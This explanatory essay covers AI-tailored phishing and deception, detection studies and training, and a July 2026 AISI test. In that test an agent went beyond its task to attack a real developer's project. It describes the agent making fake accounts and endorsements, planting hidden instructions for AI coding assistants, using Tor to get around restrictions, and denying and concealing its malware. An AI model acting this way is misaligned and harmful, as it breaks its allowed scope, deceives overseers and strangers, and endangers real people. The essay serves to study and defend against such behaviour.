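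The scammer had chosen an identity that suited the target, since a writer is likely to be pleased that a famous author admires their work. The text was less well tailored, opening with "Hi, Poldrack" and describing the book much as its back cover might. When Poldrack asked Anthropic's Claude to analyse the messages, Claude noted that each reply addressed his points in order and that the messages contained nothing that only Epstein could have written. Claude couldn't tell whether a model was running the conversation or a person was using one to write every message.

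Because the scammer had impersonated a real person, Poldrack could check with Epstein's office, which confirmed that Epstein hadn't sent the emails and said that many other authors had received similar ones. If the scammer had invented an admirer instead, Poldrack would have had no office to contact, but he might never have replied.

### Why a second endorsement may add nothing

Suppose that a stranger sends Marta a document, and she thinks it equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A competent colleague who checked it would vouch for a safe document 80% of the time and for an unsafe one 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an endorsement on the odds that the document is safe:

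new odds = old odds × (chance of the endorsement if safe ÷ chance of the endorsement if unsafe)

One endorsement multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, from 1:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 80%. A second endorsement, from another colleague who checks independently, multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16:1, or 94%.

Now suppose both endorsements come from one colleague with two accounts. Once the first has arrived, the second will follow whether or not the document is safe, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 80%. If the person behind both accounts is the fraudster, who would vouch for anything, even the first endorsement provides no evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

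Marta usually can't tell which of these situations she is in. Suppose a third of people who send unsafe documents invent all the endorsements, while people who send safe ones never do. The last column below shows how sure she should be that the document is safe if everyone who comments on it vouches for it.

| Endorsements | Independent colleagues | One colleague with several accounts | A third of unsafe senders invent them |
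|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 98% | 80% | 60% |

If the witnesses may be invented, a second endorsement raises the estimated chance that the document is safe by one percentage point instead of 14, and a third lowers it slightly. This is because invented colleagues always agree, while three honest ones would all vouch for a safe document only about half the time. The figures depend on the assumptions, but unanimous praise from strangers becomes weaker evidence as invented endorsements become more common.

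In practice, sources are often only partly independent. When a second outlet republishes a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", its editor uses some judgement but may rely mainly on the first outlet's decision to print it.

Marta can do better by choosing the witness herself. If she is 64% sure after two endorsements from strangers, a third from a colleague she already knows, who checks the document independently, would raise that to 88%. The sender could not have invented that colleague but might try to impersonate them, so Marta should call the colleague rather than reply to an email.

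## Whether recipients can tell

A recipient who doubts an email may be wondering whether an AI wrote it, whether it is deceptive, or whether the sender is who they claim to be. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A message is deceptive here if it misleads the recipient about what will happen when they do what it asks.

| Email to Marta | Did an AI write it? | Is it deceptive? | Is the sender false? |
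|---|---|---|---|
| A sales manager uses ChatGPT to write an honest offer | Yes | No | No |
| A fraudster types a message in the name of the tax office | No | Yes | Yes |
| A former classmate, under his own name, asks her to invest in a scheme he knows is worthless | No | Yes | No |
| A bookkeeper who fears her employer asks an honest question under an invented name | No | No | Yes |

Marta could correctly spot the AI writing in the sales manager's email, take it as a sign of fraud, and miss a genuine offer. She could also lose money if she trusts the message from the tax office because she correctly concludes that a human wrote it. AI authorship becomes a weaker sign of deception as the use of AI spreads among honest writers.

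People can be better at judging whether a text is true than whether a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 504 people rated short news texts on whether a human or a machine had written them and whether they were true. For truthful texts by AI models, participants identified the author correctly 44.6% of the time and judged the truth correctly 65.8% of the time. For false AI texts, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%. Participants may have treated falsehood as a sign of a machine, which would explain why they did worse than chance at identifying the author of truthful AI texts. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, so people might find text from current models even harder to recognise.

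### Recognising AI in conversation

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen released the best-known recent Turing test in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. Nearly 500 people took part, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each participant chatted by text with a person and a model at the same time, usually for five minutes, and then judged which was the person. In some of these chats, the researchers told the model to adopt a particular character and style.

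| Model | Taken for the human, with a persona instruction | Taken for the human, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a rate of 73% means participants noticed a difference between their two partners but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They also knew that one partner was an AI, and their only task was to identify it, whereas Marta reads her email with her mind on other things. More time didn't solve the problem. Models also passed in a separate study with 15-minute chats.

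The persona made the difference between failing and passing. Bergen suggested that models could appear human but might be less able to work out for themselves how to do it. A newer test, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), casts some doubt on this. The researchers described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write its own persona instruction. It came up with a young Finnish adult who writes casually and imperfectly. The researchers had expected Finnish participants to recognise the model, but of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With only 33 decided verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the share that were right runs from about 35% to 67%, so the test could have missed a modest ability to tell.

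Participants cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 judgements, of which two were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In older versions of this game, where humans pretended to belong to a group, language was the most reliable way to expose an outsider, but with ChatGPT 5.2 it misled people. Participants did somewhat better when they relied on what they knew about the abilities and typical behaviour of language models.

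Software might help with this judgement. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), AI models read pairs of written dialogues and had to identify which one was between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time. Models did much worse with speech in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where nine AI judges were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for human judges.

### Recognising deception

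People seem to be better at spotting phishing, at least when they are looking for it. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (September 2026), Winokur, Treiman and colleagues tested 30 online participants. After a short training session, participants sorted workplace emails that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT 5.2. About half were phishing. Participants caught 74.7% of these and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate emails. They were fairly confident even when they were wrong, averaging 70 out of 100, compared with 80 when they were right.

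Recipients relied heavily on visible warning signs, such as a generic greeting, urgent wording or an outside sender. Each additional sign raised the odds of catching a phishing email by about 46% but cut the odds of recognising a legitimate one by about 32%. A phishing email with fewer of these signs should therefore be harder to catch.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), 70 people rated emails for suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Half of them saw spear phishing emails that AI models had written from people's Instagram posts, and rated them 2.75 on average. The other half saw real phishing emails and rated them 4.44 on average. The people who saw the AI emails rated ordinary emails 3.11, slightly more suspicious than the AI phishing.

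That comparison probably exaggerates the danger. The ordinary emails came from the archive of Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and old messages about somebody else's work can look odd to an outsider. The models had also used other people's posts, so participants couldn't spot mistakes in the personal details or be persuaded by accurate ones. The study does show that AI phishing can look plausible to people it wasn't written for. Participants tended to be more suspicious of emails that seemed less personalised or whose sender seemed less credible.

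Recipients of phishing emails in real inboxes gave similar reasons. Heiding and colleagues (2026) asked participants why they had or hadn't trusted the email. About 40% of answers in the two AI groups mentioned the personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the group that received the human experts' email and none in the control group. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion. Participants gave these reasons after the fact, about a week later for those who didn't click, so they may not be the real causes.

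The same cue can also have opposite effects on different people. *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment by the same group that offered students a Starbucks gift card. One kind of answer was "I wanted the reward and appreciated the gift", and another was "The company would never give away things for free". A warning to distrust free gifts would have helped the first group but not the second, who already distrusted them. A sender who knows which group someone belongs to can tailor the offer to that person.

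### Recognising a false sender

There is little direct evidence on whether people can recognise a false identity. Turing tests come close, but participants judge only whether their partner is human, and a human can also lie about who they are. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that in Turing's original game, a man impersonated a particular woman. It also notes that most research on models that imitate particular people has compared the model's survey answers or choices in games with the real person's. A close match on these measures doesn't show that the model would fool the person's friends.

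A long conversation gives a recipient more chances to notice a contradiction, but also more time to grow fond of the sender. The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment came to trust the agent, but nobody had warned them that either of their chat partners might be fake. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well they could have detected the agent if warned.

Shared knowledge may help recipients recognize an AI agent. In Jones and Bergen's test, students at UC San Diego did slightly better than people recruited online. One explanation, suggested by UC San Diego, is that the students could question each other about shared experiences, such as details of the campus. Marta could similarly ask a supposed colleague about something that happened at last month's trade meeting. A wrong answer would be stronger evidence than a right one, because an agent might have found the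 right answer online.

### Which cues survive tailoring

| Cue | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Spelling and translation errors | Fluent writing removes them, even without tailoring |
| A generic greeting | The recipient's name replaces it |
| An irrelevant topic | Research on the recipient removes it, if the facts are right |
| An unexpected request | It remains, though a good pretext makes it seem more normal |
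| A sender the recipient can't verify | It remains, unless the sender has taken over a real person's account |
| Pressure to act | It often remains, but a patient sender can do without it |

The request is the hardest cue to remove because it is the reason for the message. A persona can chat for a week before making a request, but it must eventually make one.

Pressure matters partly because it shortens the time people spend thinking. In Loth and colleagues' study, participants who took more than 34 seconds over a text correctly judged whether it was true 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster judgements. But participants chose their own speed, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

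The email security company Proofpoint claims that the signals that filters have relied on, such as awkward language and reused templates, are fading. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes Proofpoint's main example, a sender who contacted more than 30 estate agents at the same company, each from a different account and about a different property, then asked all of them to join a video meeting.

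Proofpoint has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a method that looks at what a message is trying to achieve. A single campaign also can't show how common the pattern is. The example contains some long-known warning signs too. In one thread, an enquiry sent at 2:58 a.m. led 13 minutes later to a meeting invitation that demanded "immediate attention". The best clue was that all the agents received the same request. None of them could see this alone, but the company could have noticed if several had reported it.

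The article also cites more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 that involved AI. Without figures for earlier years, that number can't show a trend. The count may also depend on victims recognising AI, which the Turing tests suggest people do badly.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one message in a thousand is deceptive and Marta detects deception as well as Winokur and colleagues' participants did. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are deceptive, and she flags about 75 of them. She also flags 11.2% of the 99,900 honest messages, or about 11,190. Of the roughly 11,260 messages she flags, about one in 150 is deceptive.

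Catching more of the deceptive messages hardly changes this, but raising fewer false alarms changes it a lot.

| Deceptive messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 74.7% | 11.2% | 0.7% |
| 97% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| 74.7% | 1% | 7% |
| 74.7% | 0.1% | 43% |

Marta probably wouldn't flag 11% of her mail. The participants had just had phishing training and saw about as many phishing emails as legitimate ones. Someone whose mail is nearly all legitimate would probably flag fewer messages and miss more of the deceptive ones.

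Her alarms will also be right more often if she examines only the kinds of messages that are more likely to be deceptive, such as unexpected requests from strangers. If one in 20 of those requests is deceptive, 26% of her alarms will be right at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

### Training

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and used ten simulated emails over eight months.

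Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and how recently employees had completed their annual security course made no clear difference. The choice of email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people willing to finish it may have been more careful to begin with.

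Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns at a US university between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page made an employee 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click the next time. Everyone who clicked was sent to the page, so the study can't separate the page's effect from the click's. The page's design seems to matter, because the increase largely disappeared when the page discussed emotions and mental shortcuts or urged people to report suspicious emails.

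*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more encouraging result: simulated emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. But susceptibility was lowest in August, when about a quarter of employees were on leave in any given week, and rose again afterwards. Since the choice of email can change the failure rate so much, a fall over time is convincing only if an untrained group receives the same emails.

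Training may help even less against tailored messages. In the hospital trial, each email went to a large group, so the trial didn't test this. Tailoring or fluent writing removes three of the nine warning signs that Winokur and colleagues taught participants: generic greetings, lack of personalisation and grammatical errors. Lessons on unexpected requests and ways to verify a sender should stay useful longer.

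### AI filters

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. It caught every AI-written email, and all its misses were everyday phishing from public databases. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to their participants, and it wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails.

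Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If Claude wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. With a 15% false-alarm rate and one deceptive message in a thousand, only about one alarm in 155 would be right, which is no better than the human participants' result. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be right.

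Claude often based its suspicion on the sender's address or other information about the sender, so it might do worse with messages from a real account that a fraudster has taken over. Models caught more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. For some models, including one from Mistral, asking whether an email was suspicious also produced many false alarms.

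Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, which is cheap if it prevents even an occasional loss. A filter can also check every message equally thoroughly, which a busy person can't do.

### Labels and separate channels

If a message were labelled as written by an AI, Marta still wouldn't know who sent it or whether it was deceptive. Fraudsters would leave out the label that honest senders use, so an unlabelled message might seem more trustworthy than it should. Asking the model doesn't solve this, since none of the models Gressel and colleagues tested admitted to being an AI when instructed to deny it. Loth and colleagues recommend technical markers of a text's origin that software could check, but they present this as an idea that still needs testing. Warnings about tailoring have also had limited success, since the personality-matched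 adverts kept their advantage despite a popup warning.

A recipient can check the sender's identity directly through a separate channel. Marta could call the supposed sender on a number she already has, or find the organisation's official website without using the link. Some of the models Heiding and colleagues tested gave this advice. Checking this way worked for Poldrack when he contacted David Epstein's office.

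None of these studies measured how many losses such checks prevent, but the time they take can be estimated. Suppose ten of every 1,000 messages Marta receives contain an unexpected request for money, a password or access to files, and the one deceptive message is among them. If she checks each request with a three-minute call, she would spend half an hour per 1,000 messages, and one call in ten would uncover a fraud.

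A call can't expose every deception. The former classmate with the worthless scheme would answer his own phone, and a persona may supply an accomplice's number. In those cases, Marta has to check what the message offers or asks for. The outsider who exposed the malicious code in the July 2026 test did this by running it in a sealed environment, which works no matter who wrote the code.

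## The July 2026 UK test in which an agent tailored its approach unprompted

The agent that wrote this malicious code was supposed to break into a practice network. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it and a few other agents instead acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026.

The most serious case involved open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anyone can also propose a change by opening a pull request, a public page that shows the new code and lets people comment. The change takes effect only if a maintainer, a person who looks after the project, accepts it. The maintainer may know nothing about the contributor except an account name.

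### The test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, the simulated networks where it runs capture-the-flag exercises. It tested seven models over 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests in their public products.

In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the instructions ruled out the intended route. The software company Hyrax (2026) notes that nobody told the agents whether they could interact with real people.

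AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its own model, Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures amount to 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are a poor basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI hasn't shown it tested both under matching conditions. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's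 AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably one of those later agents.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions, including the attempts to win over a maintainer. The incident therefore provides little more than one example of an agent tailoring its approach to people.

### From the task to a stranger's project

The main run lasted about 34 hours. After its permitted attempts failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the practice network was contacting GitHub, and it searched the site for software the machine might be downloading. One project's name matched a word from the exercise's theme. This led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in its network records. Neither developer was connected to AISI or the test.

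The agent planned to hide malicious code in one developer's software, wait for a machine in the range to install the update, and then take control of it. The Hacker News describes every step of this reasoning as wrong. If the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have compromised people working on the software and anyone who later downloaded it. That may have been only a few people, since Järviniemi and colleagues indicate that the project's releases had few downloads.

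In its reasoning, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning simulated characters in the exercise. In October, AISI ran follow-up experiments to examine the agent's belief that these people were simulated.

Before it opened the pull request, the agent researched both maintainers. It confirmed that one of their email addresses worked and used the dates and times of past code changes to estimate when its target would be online. Along with the hidden code, the pull request included a working bug fix, which gave the maintainer a legitimate reason to want the change.

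### The personas, the false reviewer and the emails

The agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks and created several accounts. Hyrax reports that the agent modelled some of them on real contributors. One account submitted the code. Another, posing as a user of the software, wrote that it had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked it.

The agent used this second account to post fake endorsements. The Record, citing AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, reports that the agent timed them to look like independent feedback. Two comments posted minutes apart might have exposed the agent.

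Accounts differ on when the endorsements began. The Record reports that the agent posted some before anyone challenged the code and more afterward, while The Hacker News and Hyrax describe them only as a response to the challenge. Early endorsements would have been part of the agent's original plan to get the code accepted, and later ones an attempt to keep it from being rejected.

The agent also emailed developers directly. Hyrax counts five targeted emails, some with malicious files, and Risky Bulletin says that two people received malware. The Record says the agent used invented identities and tried to persuade the developers to approve its changes. AISI says it had never seen a model aim social engineering at real people. OpenAI's agents also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but that attack targeted computer systems.

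Some of the agent's messages were hidden instructions, planted where it expected AI coding assistants to read and follow them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the maintainer's public profile mentioned using such assistants, so the agent may also have based this approach on what it knew about its target.

### What the agent wrote in Danish

Press accounts differ on whether the agent switched to Danish, signed off in Danish or used a Danish name. Writing the whole message in Danish would be tailoring by language, and inventing a Danish name would be tailoring by identity if the agent chose it for that recipient. A Danish sign-off would be a little of both. Even a word or two of Danish suggests that the sender and recipient share a language, though it doesn't make the email easier to understand.

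Hyrax gives the most specific account, in which the agent signed one message in Danish, "apparently after identifying the target as a Danish speaker". AISI's own summary of the incident doesn't mention Danish, so the best-supported conclusion is only that the agent probably ended one email in Danish, to a developer it took for a Danish speaker.

The agent's reason is less certain. Hyrax's "apparently" marks the motive as an inference, and the agent may instead have been staying in character. If it was already writing as a Danish persona, it might have signed off the same way to anyone, so the sign-off would not show that it had adapted to this reader. Settling the question would require the reasoning the agent wrote just before it sent the email.

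There is also no sign that the Danish helped. A developer who works on GitHub probably reads English comfortably, and a stranger who signs off an English message in Danish might seem friendly or slightly odd.

### How the agent responded to a warning

A GitHub user with no role in the project read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. Constantin reports that the agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair". It denied that the code was harmful but also claimed that it had included the malicious part by accident, which concedes that the malicious part was there.

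The agent then rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence and posted more endorsements from its other accounts. It tried three versions of the hidden code in all, introducing each new one after an objection to the previous one. It considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer closed the pull request.

Risky Bulletin, citing AISI's technical report, says that Mythos 5 pulled back from some more extensive hacking. AISI also says that none of the agents tried to break out of the sealed environment that separated them from AISI's other systems.

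### Which acts were tailoring

Much of what the agent did was ordinary deception it could have used on any maintainer. The table sorts the agent's main acts by the definitions of tailoring.

| Act | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the maintainers | Neither | It changed no message by itself |
| Estimating when the maintainer would be online | Borderline | It could change when a message arrived, but not what it said or who sent it |
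| Including a working bug fix | Tailoring by content | The fix suited this project, though not necessarily this person |
| Modelling accounts on real contributors | Tailoring by identity, if the maintainer would recognise the resemblance | Otherwise it only made the accounts look realistic |
| Posing as a user of the software | Tailoring by identity | A maintainer has reason to listen to the project's users |
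| Signing an email in Danish | Tailoring by language, probably | It seems to reflect a belief about the recipient |
| Planting instructions for AI coding assistants | Tailoring by content, possibly | The maintainer's profile mentioned such tools, but the reader would be software |
| Timing endorsements to look independent | Plain deception | It would mislead any reader |
| Denying the malware and rewriting the record | Plain deception | It depended on nothing about the recipient |

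The clearest tailoring was the false reviewer identity, which made sense only in relation to this project, whereas the sign-off was a detail in one email. None of the published descriptions shows the agent adapting to a recipient's culture, unless its use of Danish counts. Hyrax calls the emails "targeted", but that could just mean the agent chose the recipients. Without the text of the emails, it isn't possible to say how much they drew on the agent's research.

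The incident can't show whether tailoring made the agent more persuasive, because there was no untailored version to compare and the attempt failed.

### Who stopped it

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the code. The Hacker News gives more credit to the bystander who read the change and said publicly what was wrong with it. Both probably mattered, since the bystander gave the warning and the maintainer had the power to act on it. The outcome might have been different if they had relied on the false reviewer's comment or the contributor's manner.

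AISI's security team discovered the problem separately on the morning of 28 July, when it noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The response was quick, but the discovery came late. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the alert came from its general security monitoring. Ordinary visits to GitHub might not have stood out, since the agents had permission to use the internet. The agent was noticed because it tried to hide its traffic.

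AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, where a technical barrier would have been more reliable.

### Responses from AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery. By then it had told GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI also said it would ask METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review the incident. It promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring of tests, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October.

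Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was mainly about testing. The company said that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledged a series of unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and promised an in-depth analysis. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company said in August that both its security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident, and it paused some external cyber tests. In October, Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

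OpenAI confirmed AISI's findings, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. OpenAI's model played a much smaller part in the incident, taking two actions in a single run.

Pinsent Masons reports that some outside commentators suspected a publicity stunt. Others suggested that the leading developers wanted to frighten governments into rules that would hold back open-source competitors. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected these theories. In Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), he says it makes no sense to him that the companies would set their own models up to fail. AISI's account also includes several of its own mistakes, which seems unlikely if the test were a stunt.

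### Did the test invite the behaviour?

A more serious objection is that the test's design made the behaviour unsurprising. AISI gave an agent a hacking task, removed the filters meant to prevent harm, connected it to the internet and, in some runs, told it in effect that the proper solution was forbidden. The instructions also encouraged it to try different methods when one failed. If it then tried a method that nobody had ruled out, the people who wrote the task might be mostly at fault.

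AISI partly accepts this, saying that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It lists the misconfigured instructions, the open internet and the missing prohibition among the causes. It also warns that a few events under unusual conditions can't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

But AISI replies that the setup doesn't fully explain what happened. In some runs, the agent went beyond its task even though its instructions were enough to solve the task as intended. Testing advanced models with open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice, and AISI hadn't expected behaviour this severe. It also hadn't been clear that a model trained to behave well would need to be told not to deceive strangers.

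The counts give AISI some support. In 112 of the 122 runs, agents with internet access took no unsanctioned action that AISI could find, so these conditions weren't enough on their own. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the published counts don't show how many of those runs had the faulty instructions, and some of the models may have lacked the skill to attempt such an attack.

The missing prohibition is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Professional security testers sometimes deceive people, but only with the client's agreement and only within the client's organisation. They would not normally treat the lack of a rule against deceiving an unrelated programmer as permission to do it. A list of forbidden targets wouldn't have solved the problem either, because, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, nobody would think to include an unrelated maintainer.

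The objection applies mainly to the claim that the agent would do the same in ordinary use, which AISI doesn't make. It is a weaker argument against calling the tailoring unprompted. The blocked route and the instruction to keep trying can explain why the agent looked for another way in, but the instruction didn't tell it to research a maintainer or invent a satisfied user of the maintainer's software.

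## What unprompted tailoring shows about an agent's reasoning

An agent that invents a satisfied user of a project's software to persuade the project's maintainer seems to have some idea of whom that maintainer would listen to. It could also be repeating a trick it would try on anybody. Both explanations fit a single run, but only the first would lead us to expect a different approach with someone else.

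### Three kinds of belief

Target modelling means forming and using beliefs about a particular person, such as what they know, which language they speak or how they are likely to react. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, including what it is and whether its actions affect the real world. Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion or knowledge that someone is testing it.

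An agent can use beliefs about its reader, recognise its own situation or suspect a test without doing the other two. A program that reads Marta Zielińska's staff page and writes her an email about sales tax uses beliefs about her, and it works just as well if its model cannot tell whether anyone will send the email. An agent clearing out old files may recognise that it is on a live server, where a deletion is permanent, without considering any person or suspecting a test. A model may also suspect a test and be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work.

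Hacking contests complicate this because every contestant knows it is in an exercise. AISI's researchers therefore looked separately for suspicion that the surroundings were simulated and suspicion that the exercise was secretly a test of alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. A model has less reason to hold back if it thinks the people it encounters aren't real, but more reason if it suspects its conduct is being tested.

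### The argument and its premises

The case for taking the July behaviour seriously has four premises:

1. Nobody told the agent to tailor its approach.
2. The approach it chose depended on facts it had found about the person.
3. That kind of dependence requires target modelling in the service of a goal.
4. An agent that does this unasked in one setting may do it in another.

If all four are true, unprompted tailoring is worth tracking even though this attempt failed.

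The agent's standing instructions support the first premise, since they mentioned neither persuasion nor the people who maintain software. The agent also chose its particular approach itself. An instruction to play a hacker arguably implies some deceit, because real hackers often deceive people, but that would only make social engineering in general less surprising. There are stronger objections to the other three premises.

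### Did the approach depend on the person?

A model's training text contains many accounts of phishing and of attacks on open-source projects. These accounts typically include a helpful newcomer, a useful fix and a second user who vouches for it. An agent could reproduce that story and fill in whatever names it had. The facts it had found about a maintainer would then change the wording, but the plan would be the same for any maintainer.

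The agent's notes only partly fit this explanation. When a run grows too long for a model to process at once, the surrounding software has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues published a redacted version of the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. It recorded the maintainer's email provider, recent public activity and use of AI coding tools. The agent had already posted a bug report that referred to functions inside the maintainer's program. It planned to propose a code change if the report got no response, and it considered mentioning the maintainer by username so that a notification would reach their inbox. The agent's next steps thus depended on how it expected one recipient to behave.

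The notes also wrongly described the maintainer as an AI agent, when the evidence showed only a person who used an AI coding assistant. The hidden instructions in the bug report were meant for an AI, which fit that description, but the agent may not have written them in response to this maintainer in particular. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in five of eight other runs that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for it. This frequency suggests that the tactic is probably part of the model's general repertoire.

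The Danish sign-off could have a simpler explanation. Chat models usually reply in the language a person uses, and they adjust their grammar toward a partner's without being told to. The same tendency could produce a little Danish in an email to a Danish speaker. The second premise would then be true of the sign-off, because the agent responded to a fact about the recipient, but the third would be false, because the agent didn't expect the Danish to help.

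That habit can't explain the careful timing of the false endorsements that The Record describes. To time them that way, the agent needed some idea of how a reader would interpret them. But the timing would have misled almost any reader, so it is better evidence that the agent modelled readers in general than that it modelled this particular reader.

The second and third premises therefore seem to hold for the bug report and the fallback plan, but they remain unproven for the Danish, the detail that looks most personal.

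### Did the agent think it was playing a game?

In its reasoning, the agent called its targets simulated characters. If it was only playing a role in what it thought was a simulation, it could still have modelled its target, as a novelist works out what a character would fall for. Role-play mainly challenges the fourth premise, because an agent that deceives only fictional people is much less dangerous to real ones. In August, AISI described the evidence on what the agent believed as "a mixed picture".

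Järviniemi and colleagues tested the role-play explanation by replaying the incident. They took the summary from just before the malicious code change and replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise, or that the attack would affect real people. Models resumed the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated every website and tool so that nothing reached the internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They also gave the models the same summaries and asked directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

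Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. But with about four or more clarifications, when the model was given the same information and asked about the attack directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, or 12% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%). The prohibition stopped most of the attacks, although the clarifications, which gave facts about the people involved, had stopped none on their own. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the people were fictional, those facts should have had more effect.

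Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

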